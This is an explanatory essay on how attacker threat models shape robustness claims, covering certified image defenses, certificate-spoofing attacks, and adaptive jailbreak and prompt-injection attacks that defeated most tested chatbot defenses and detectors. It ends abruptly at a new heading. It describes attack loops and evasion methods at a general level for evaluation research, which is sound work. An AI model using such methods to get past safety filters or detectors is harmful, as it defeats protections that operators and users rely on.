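# Who decides the attacker's assumed strength when AI defenses are certified

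## What a robustness claim assumes about the attacker

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. An attacker may alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, or word a request so that a chatbot gives instructions its developer trained it to withhold. Any claim that a defense against such attacks works has the form "defense D holds against attackers of class A, judged by criterion S," even if its author doesn't spell it out.

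Changing the assumed attacker or the criterion for a successful attack can turn a pass into a fail, even when the defense, which gets most of the attention, stays the same. Suppose a chatbot's filter stops every one of a thousand published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). This shows that the filter holds against people who copy those prompts from the internet, but not whether it holds against someone who spends a week writing new ones. The criterion matters too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many automated graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. A grader that required usable harmful instructions would give the same defense a better score on the same transcripts.

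A robustness claim needs to state the attacker's limits. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the network's weights or swap the picture for a different one, and no defense of this kind survives that. A claim with no stated attacker is therefore often either trivially false or impossible to test. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the stated assumptions about the attacker, known as the threat model, as part of the defense itself. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if a defense claims to withstand changes up to a certain size by one measure, an attack that breaks it by some other measure is useful research but doesn't refute the claim. This rule is fair, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the threat model, since that person decides in advance what will count as failure.

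### The parameters of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues sort assumptions about the attacker into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks in nearly the same way, by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Dividing these categories slightly further and adding the success criterion gives six parameters.

| Parameter | Example for an image classifier | Example for a chatbot |
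|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a stop sign come out as any other sign | Obtain instructions for building an explosive |
| Budget | Change no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255 | Send at most 1,000 prompts |
| Access | Read the network's weights (white-box) | Read only the chatbot's replies (black-box) |
| Knowledge of the defense | Know that the defender adds random noise, and how much, but not the particular draws | Know that a filter screens replies, but not how the developer trained it |
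| Adaptivity | Compute the change afresh against the noise-adding defense | Reword the prompt after each refusal |
| Success criterion | The classifier gives a wrong label to an image it had labelled correctly | A grader judges the reply both harmful and usable |

Access and knowledge are easy to confuse, but someone may know exactly how a filter works and still be unable to see inside the copy that guards a particular chatbot. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, a convention that dates back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key or a fresh batch of random noise, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A defense that survives an attacker who has the weights also survives one who doesn't, but the reverse doesn't follow.

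The right budget also depends on the task. Limiting the attacker to small changes makes sense for photographs, because a small change doesn't alter the subject of the photograph. It makes little sense for malware, because the attacker can rewrite any amount of the program as long as it still does its damage. The task also narrows which of the attacker's goals matter. The operator of a malware detector worries about malicious files that pass as benign and may not care about benign files flagged as malicious.

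Assumptions about whether the attacker adapts to the defense have caused the most trouble in practice. After seeing adaptive attacks defeat a series of published defenses, Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests against attackers who don't adapt have very limited value.

### Three things called "certified"

The word "certified" turns up in this field with three unrelated meanings, and they offer very different degrees of assurance.

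A mathematical certificate proves, usually for one input at a time, that no attack within stated limits can change the system's output. In formal certification, an organisation with recognised standing finds that a product meets a published standard. Security schemes of this type state the attacker's assumed strength as a score called attack potential. A developer can also judge for itself that its safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, are good enough for release.

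Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, mostly have only the developer's finding. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, in which developers first state the requirements they want their own safeguards to satisfy. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In both documents, AISI encourages developers to write down A and S themselves, where others can inspect them.

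The shared vocabulary does some harm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the unqualified word "certification" leads users to expect an absolute gain in security, and that an operator who believes in the guarantee may skip other precautions. They were writing about mathematical certificates, the strictest of the three.

### What a mathematical certificate covers

A mathematical certificate is the most exact statement of an attacker class that anyone has produced. The best-known method for producing one is randomized smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of the guarantee that later work builds on.

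Start with any image classifier. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input, run the classifier, and record the label. Repeat many times. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label comes up most often. If that label has probability p, and p is more than one half, then the smoothed classifier provably returns the same label for every image closer to the input than

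R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance means the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

The proof considers the worst case. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops most after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That classifier still gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. The share stays above one half, and the label survives, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot support a larger guarantee, so the set of changes it rules out is exactly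 a ball. The attacker class has this shape because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, not because anyone studied what attackers do.

If σ is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the top label has probability 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. No viewer would notice if every value changed by one step out of 255, but the L2 size of that change is √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.52. This is larger than R, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

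The invisible one-step change falls outside the certificate, so the proof gives no assurance either way about whether it would fool the classifier. Yet the certificate does cover a change of L2 size 1.0, which could move one pixel by the full 255 steps and leave a speck that anyone might spot. Measuring by the largest single change instead (the L∞ norm) reverses this. Under a common limit of 8 steps per value, the one-step change is well inside and the speck is far outside. Raising the top label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases R to about 1.55, which is just enough for the L2 certificate to cover the one-step change too.

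The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network and the method has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, certifying each image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 of the benchmark's test images would take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

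Results have improved considerably since 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. It reported certified accuracy on ImageNet of up to 71.1%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, varied the amount of noise from image to image. The table shows the 2019 figures beside the results from the 2025 paper.

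| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion clean-up, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion clean-up, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The two middle rows show the same system with different noise settings. Against an attacker limited to radius 1.0, the setting of 0.5 is clearly better. Against an attacker who can reach 2.0, that setting certifies nothing, because even a unanimous vote among the 10,000 samples used would certify a radius of only about 1.6. Which defense is stronger therefore depends on the radius someone picks. Varying the noise per image reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

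In practice, defenders may choose the radius for reasons that have little to do with attackers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that rejects suspicious images. The defender sets it to the largest radius that keeps the rate of false alarms on clean images acceptable, so the attacker's assumed strength depends on how many false alarms the defender will tolerate. For one version of the detector, on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate rises from 4.0% at a radius of 0.05 to 32.2% at 0.5.

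Newer methods can drop the sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks with a known limit K on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the two-class case, dividing the size of the network's output by K gives a certified radius with no residual chance of error. The approach now works for networks of one to two billion parameters, far larger than earlier ones of this type. The assumed attacker is the same as in 2019, limited by L2 distance.

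### Valid certificates on wrong labels

Even if we accept the assumed attacker class, a certificate doesn't settle what counts as a successful attack. The proof shows that the label won't change within the radius, but not that the label is right.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this gap. An ordinary attack makes the smallest change that gets an image misclassified, so the altered image ends up near the boundary between classes, where its noisy copies receive different labels and the certified radius is small or there is no certificate. The paper's Shadow Attack makes a larger change that moves the image deep into the wrong class, where the noisy copies receive the same label. It keeps the change hard to see by penalising shifts in overall colour, roughness, and differences between the red, green and blue channels, which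 leaves mostly soft lightening and darkening. The system then mislabels the image and issues a certificate for the wrong label. In one example, the altered image received a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph.

The theorem still holds, but the certificate describes the neighbourhood of the image the system received, which the attacker had already moved outside the neighbourhood of the original. The attack is therefore outside class A in the opening formula, and the user can't tell this from the certificate.

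On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates were larger on average than the genuine ones at every noise level tested, for instance 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, they were larger only at the lowest noise level, 0.31 against 0.30, although the accompanying text describes them as larger on average there too. At σ = 0.5, the spoofed ImageNet certificates averaged 0.38 and the genuine ones 0.61. To save computing time, the ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, which may have weakened it. A different certified defense, built to limit the change to each pixel value, did worse. Among its smaller models set to withstand changes of 8 steps out of 255, about 33% of attack images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only about 28% of untouched images received one for the right label.

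Cullen and colleagues describe a certificate as measuring the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It measures this whether the starting image is clean or already doctored. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer with probability 0.75, which certifies everything but is useless. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a classifier that always names the same class can score arbitrarily high on a popular metric, average certified radius. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where it is pointless to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used them this way and found minimal adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks did.

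The exercise is still useful. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on L2 or L∞ distance match real threats poorly, but they expect a system that fails under those limits to fail under more realistic ones too. On that view, robustness within a radius is a minimum requirement, and its main advantage is that everyone can agree on what it means.

### Why attacks on chatbots have no agreed size

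Language models have no standard limit on how far an attacker may change the input, and Rando and colleagues attribute this to what counts as a failure. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack, so researchers needed a rule to ensure that the altered image still showed a cat. They required it to stay within a small distance of the original. A jailbreak has no original prompt to measure from, because the developer wants the chatbot never to give certain help, whatever the prompt. Role-play, gibberish suffixes, very long prompts and patient persuasion all count as attacks, and so does retraining the model if the attacker has the weights.

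The criterion for a successful attack is also loose, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Testers commonly ask another language model to judge the replies, so a defense that used the same judge to filter its outputs would automatically score as perfectly safe. Success is easier to check for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because testers can see whether the model took a forbidden action, such as sending an email. But the range of possible injected text is as unbounded as the range of jailbreaks.

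Researchers have still proposed different units for measuring attacks. Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart in text, which consists of discrete words, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random parts of the prompt instead. *Bounded Reachability &amp; Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) keeps a radius but measures it among embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. This makes the mathematics work, but attackers type words, and it is hard to say which sentences, if any, a given radius covers.

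Counting characters is closer to what an attacker does. SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the results. Its certificate assumed that a jailbreak suffix always stops working once the defense has altered k or more of its characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small open models and found that it rarely holds, because the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters are altered. They replaced it with a weaker assumption, that a suffix altered in at least k places still works with probability at most ε. In their example, an organisation picks ε = 5%, which gives k = 6 on the measured curve for one automated attack on Meta's Llama 2. No value of k would achieve ε = 1%, because the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. An attack less sensitive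 to altered characters would require a larger k for the same ε, and they say that no universal range exists. They also assume that the attacker can't adjust the suffix while the defense is sampling. The certificate therefore depends on the measured fragility of one family of attacks, whereas smoothing for images assumes nothing about the attack beyond its size.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tried to set a common standard for comparing attacks on language models, as L2 and L∞ limits had done for images. They limit how improbable the text can be, judged by how often each pair of neighbouring word fragments occurs in a huge sample of ordinary writing, and they also report how much computation each attack uses. The cut-off lets through 99.9% of natural text but blocks the strongest attack in its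 original form. After they rebuilt that attack to stay within the limit, it still succeeded on 82% of tasks on average across ten open models, down from 89%. The limit is useful for comparing attacks, but it does not constrain an attacker who writes fluent, persuasive messages, because these pass the filter.

A bigger radius isn't always better for text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by the words "Do not answer this." Those four added tokens arguably make the harmful request harmless, so a certificate that guaranteed the same verdict on both versions would guarantee a wrong verdict on one of them.

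The field could agree on an artificial problem, such as jailbreaks confined to a prefix of fixed length, much as it once agreed on small changes to pixels. Rando and colleagues recommend such problems for scientific work, where comparability matters most. Such a problem wouldn't help someone decide whether a chatbot is fit for release, because real attackers won't keep to the prefix.

For image classifiers, convention and the geometry of Gaussian noise determined class A. For a chatbot, people have to choose it, which leaves open how strong the assumed attacker should be and who should decide.

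## The case for the strongest possible attacker

Researchers who specialise in breaking defenses tend to assume the strongest attacker they can. They consider a defense robust only if it survives someone who knows how it works, designs an attack to fit it and has plenty of computing power. They don't think every real attacker is this capable, but they reason that a defense that holds against such a person will also hold against weaker ones, while surviving a weak attacker doesn't show that the defense did anything.

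### From ciphers to image classifiers

The oldest part of this view concerns what the attacker knows. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography that listed six requirements for a cipher system. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of military messages, so armies needed ciphers for use in the field, where the enemy could capture codebooks. The second requirement, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on the secrecy of anything but its key and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. In his closing remarks, reproduced in a presentation at ARCSI's *13es rencontres Guillot*, a French cryptology meeting, he wrote that a cipher is good only if the master who invented it can't break it either.

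Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense must withstand an attacker who knows the system as well as its designer does. But the principle covers only the attacker's knowledge, not their resources. Kerckhoffs's first requirement was merely that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, and he thought tactical messages mattered for just a few hours.

The assumption about resources comes from modern cryptography. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cryptographers typically define security against every possible attacker within some computational limit. A common limit is polynomial time, which means the attacker's work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. Nobody has to guess who the attackers are or how much money they have, and defenders can use a longer key for more margin. AI defenses have nothing like a key to lengthen,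 so researchers who borrowed the idea had to set the limit another way.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed methods for detecting doctored images. This was the first round in a cycle of proposed and broken defenses that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces through the following years. An attacker with full access to an image classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The standard attack takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. In the next round, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on disrupting this calculation. Some included a step with no usable gradient.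 Others added randomness, so that each calculation pointed a different way, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them, which made the defenses look stronger than they were.

Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation to calculate the direction when a step had no gradient, and they averaged over many draws when a defense was random. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, within the limits that each defense's paper had set. One paper had dismissed an attack over a larger range of its defense's random settings as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole range, the defense's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

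They concluded that artificially capping an attacker's computing power, for instance at fewer than several thousand steps, isn't meaningful, and argued that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defense more robust. They defined an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defender has fixed every detail, using knowledge of those details and restricted only by the threat model.

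One of the nine defenses held up well under the strict test, which shows that the test could distinguish between defenses. That defense, adversarial training, generates new attack images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The resulting classifier still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original paper's claims.

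Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into rules in their 2019 guidelines. They also asked researchers not to cite one of Carlini and Wagner's earlier experiments as a reason to run easy tests. In that experiment, the attacker didn't know that a detector was present, and the aim was to show that some detectors failed even then.

Researchers took up adaptive testing quickly but often did it badly. The share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Using only published techniques, they broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Many of the original tests had reused an attack adapted to a different defense. The developers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth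 didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Much of this practice lapsed when researchers turned to language models. Developers of new defenses usually tested them with a static attack (a fixed list of prompts that had worked on an earlier model) or with a generic attack program given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, consider this worse than the testing done in image research a decade earlier. In October 2025 they reported the results of stronger attacks on twelve well-known defenses.

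They describe three levels of attacker access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and black-box with only the final text. At every level, they assume the attacker has a large amount of computing power.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one works, selects the most promising and updates the search. They ran this loop in four ways:

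- Gradient methods calculate which words to swap, much as image attacks calculate pixel changes. These remain unreliable for text, and the team used one against a single defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress. For each target, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search methods ask a language model to rewrite the best candidates so far, over up to 800 queries.
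- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The defenses fell into four groups. Three of the defenses add protective wording to the prompt. Spotlighting sets off part of the text with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses an optimised instruction to resist jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates assistants with access to email, calendars and similar tools, the static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time.

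Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request tested, and StruQ also failed in every case.

Four more defenses put a separate detector in front of the model. The search attack got past three of them about 90% of the time or more, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last two defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, and both failed.

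Most of the twelve defenses therefore failed more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The table gives part of the AgentDojo results, as the share of scenarios in which the attack worked.

| Defense | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
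| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI detector | 0% | 81% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

The headline figures for the two prompt-based defenses don't apply to every model, since the rates for GPT-5 Mini were lower. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise those rates too, but they didn't test this.

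Human attackers did best. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search attack covered, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and the results depend heavily on how many attempts each side gets. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios had a 75% success rate. Participants didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, so they succeeded without the knowledge that attackers are assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle.

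### The argument, premise by premise

The case starts from the premise that attackers will learn how a defense works. Tests of the defense MELON provide a rare measurement of how much that knowledge helps them. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. When the assistant ran on Meta's Llama 3.3, a search attack with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one with the full details succeeded in 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to make the defense effective.

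The next premise is that attack methods spread. Nasr and colleagues found no strategy in the search attack that they considered completely new to the literature or the internet. Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured the value of shared knowledge more directly in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two, look for prompt injections together and share notes. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the reported rates count successes within 150 queries. When Flash was also the attacker, a library of tricks that had worked on an older Gemini raised its success rate from 9% of scenarios to 27%. The library made little difference to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, which succeeded in 65% of scenarios without it and 66% with it. But when Argon started with an empty library and could add each success to it,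 its success rate reached 95%.

Specific attack texts transfer to new targets less well than general methods do. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) also assume an attacker who knows the whole system design, citing Kerckhoffs. They found that injections tuned on small open models transferred to new tasks but not to GPT-5.

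Supporters of this view also expect attacks to become cheaper, so that an attack that is expensive today will later be ordinary. The evidence concerns capability more than price. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100% of attacks by three older Gemini models with 150 queries. When Argon itself was the attacker, resistance fell to 87%, and to 66% with the full 320 queries. A tester who had only the older models would have reported a perfect score. The attackers' goals in these scenarios were harmless but unrelated actions, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor, and a model might be more suspicious of a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that someone could combine harmless steps into a harmful act.

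The last premise is that a weak test can't distinguish a good defense from an untested one, and the GPT-5 Mini columns in the table support this. The static attack scored 0% against all seven defenses and against the undefended model, so someone reading only that column could conclude that any of the seven worked perfectly. The search attack revealed differences among the defenses and suggested that some had little or no effect.

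Another argument for assuming a strong attacker is that it helps test for accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an attacker searches for it on purpose. If a powerful attacker finds nothing, that is good evidence against accidental failures too. In the same guidelines, they accept that a test's purpose should shape its method, and that a spam filter facing outsiders calls for a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

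### Defenses tested this way in 2026

OpenAI now trains and tests its models against an adaptive attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe in *GPT-Red* (2026). They trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models, using about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red may alter only material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result, but it can test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. The 2020 verdict that nobody can automate adaptive attacks no longer holds for prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues allow that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

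OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In those contest scenarios, which neither model had trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, even without the extra protections the model has in a real product. The contest's original human-written attacks no longer worked at all. GPT-5.6 did worse on the hardest held-out material, which included GPT-Red's most effective earlier attacks. There it resisted more than half the time, and 89% of the time at best. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved."

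These are good results, but the attack doesn't meet the 2018 definition of an adaptive attack. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6, but it was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was trained using GPT-Red. An attacker trained from the start against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses this stricter procedure, training a separate attacker for each model it evaluates, with or without a defense.

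Defenses from outside the largest companies have mostly done badly. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading prompt-injection defenses remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks to a trained attacker that can only query the defended model and read its replies. Open-weight models with no added defense did even worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted Gemini 4 Argon in only 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

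The clearest success came from a defense that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to extract secrets planted in the system. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code suits this task because the defender knows exactly what must not leak. Writing such a filter for harmful advice in general is much harder.

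### What the strict test can't decide

Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defense robust if it fails against any version of the attack loop. PIGuard, with a 71% attack success rate, and Spotlighting, with 99%, therefore both fail this standard, although an operator choosing between them might care about the difference. The appendix reports that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. But these medians leave out scenarios where the attack never succeeded, and query counts don't establish the price of an attack, which would take a different kind of test.

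They reply that the effort needed to break a defense can make it secure, but only if that effort is out of reach. Breaking a good cipher, for example, would take more computation than current technology can supply. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours, they argue, doesn't offer that kind of security. This is a fair reply for most of the defenses they tested, since the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model. It is less helpful for defenses that take more than a day's computing to break but are still weaker than a good cipher. Suppose that getting past one chatbot's safeguards takes a team of specialists six months, while another's fall to a prompt copied from a website. The strict test fails both, but the people deciding whether to release them would surely want to know which was harder to break.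 Critics go further and call the assumed attackers unrealistic.

Some defenses have survived strong attacks, which weakens the related worry that a test every defense fails can't guide a release decision. Adversarial training survived in 2018, and the code filter did in 2026. Nasr and colleagues also left out a family of defenses that would probably have done well and made the results look less bleak. In systems such as CaMeL, the assistant fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted material, so in most of the chosen scenarios the attack was bound to fail.

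Defenses that survive the strongest attacks tend to be narrow or have serious drawbacks. Plan-first systems suit a limited set of tasks. Adversarial training scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. PIGuard, the most resistant of the detectors, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. These results can show designers where to look for security, but no such design exists for general-purpose chatbots, so their developers will keep getting the result "not robust." Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers, a benefit their test isn't designed to measure.

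A pass is also hard to interpret, because nobody can test against the strongest possible attacker. Testers can only report that they tried hard and failed. With image classifiers they could at least check their attacks, since an attack allowed to change the picture without limit should always succeed, and a failure suggests the attack is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't work for language models, where even unrestricted automated attacks often failed without a lot of human effort. Automated attacks have improved greatly since then, but a low success rate may still reflect a weak attacker.

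In practice, "strongest possible" means the strongest attacker the tester can get, and not all testers have access to strong ones. Kurakin and colleagues note that hardly anyone can rerun published adaptive attacks on a new model, because most teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one open-source attacker they could use broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its full protections, while their own system broke 6 with 25 queries. An outside tester who relied on the public tool would have given the model a better score than Google's researchers did.

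## The case for a realistic attacker

Testing against the strongest possible attacker doesn't show whether such an attacker will ever appear. Critics of the practice want the assumed attacker to resemble real people. They argue that an operator who prepares for an all-powerful opponent spends more money and makes the system harder to use, and may still be vulnerable to a simple attack that the threat model left out.

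### Cheap attacks outside the rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that papers on image defenses mostly studied abstract games with no specific security concern behind them. In the usual game, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. But someone who wants a self-driving car to run a stop sign can knock the sign over, and has no reason to keep the change invisible. Someone who is free to choose the photograph can try ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. A defense against small pixel changes doesn't help in either case. It can even make a misclassified photograph easier to find, since adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

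*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, gave the argument its slogan. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had evaded an image-based detector, often through simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They asked researchers to include costs in their threat models, because real attackers weigh effort against gain.

People have also manipulated chatbots without using algorithms. Microsoft's Tay learned from its conversations, and Twitter users taught it to post racist tweets. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites this episode as a sign of how little an attack may require.

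In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) blame permissive assumptions about attackers for the lack of progress on defenses. They object to a 2018 rule against capping an attacker's computing power. Testers who follow it tend to give the attacker direct access to the model, without the passwords, access logs and query limits that would normally protect it. The defender then gets credit only for work on the model. All 31 defenses against misclassification attacks in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter the model's inputs or improve its performance on attack inputs. Reviewers have also seen so many defenses broken that they distrust new ones even without evidence of a flaw, and Eykholt and colleagues think this discourages researchers from improving defenses.

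Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. A nurse or doctor opens a record without good reason and makes a series of other requests to hide it. The attacker needs to know the detector's internals and a large part of the access log. An average week in the data contained 82,498 accesses, so knowing 30% of the log means knowing 24,749 of them. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 accesses and would have to infer the other 24,600 or so correctly. Someone in the IT department could see the whole log but could also bypass the detector.

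The criticism of this attack is persuasive, although the attack was less fragile than expected from the arithmetic. When the attacker knew only part of the log, the success rate fell from 100% to 25% on the covering requests, but only from 77% to 70% on the target records. The argument is weaker as an explanation for why defenses in general have stalled, because the defenses that broke in 2018 failed against attacks that stayed within the limits the defenses' own designers had set.

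Eykholt and colleagues recommend watching for an attacker's preparations, which works better for some systems than others. Attacks on image classifiers can require so many queries that they stand out from normal use. But the searches that broke language-model defenses in 2025 typically needed no more queries than a busy user might send in a day.

### What outsiders can reach

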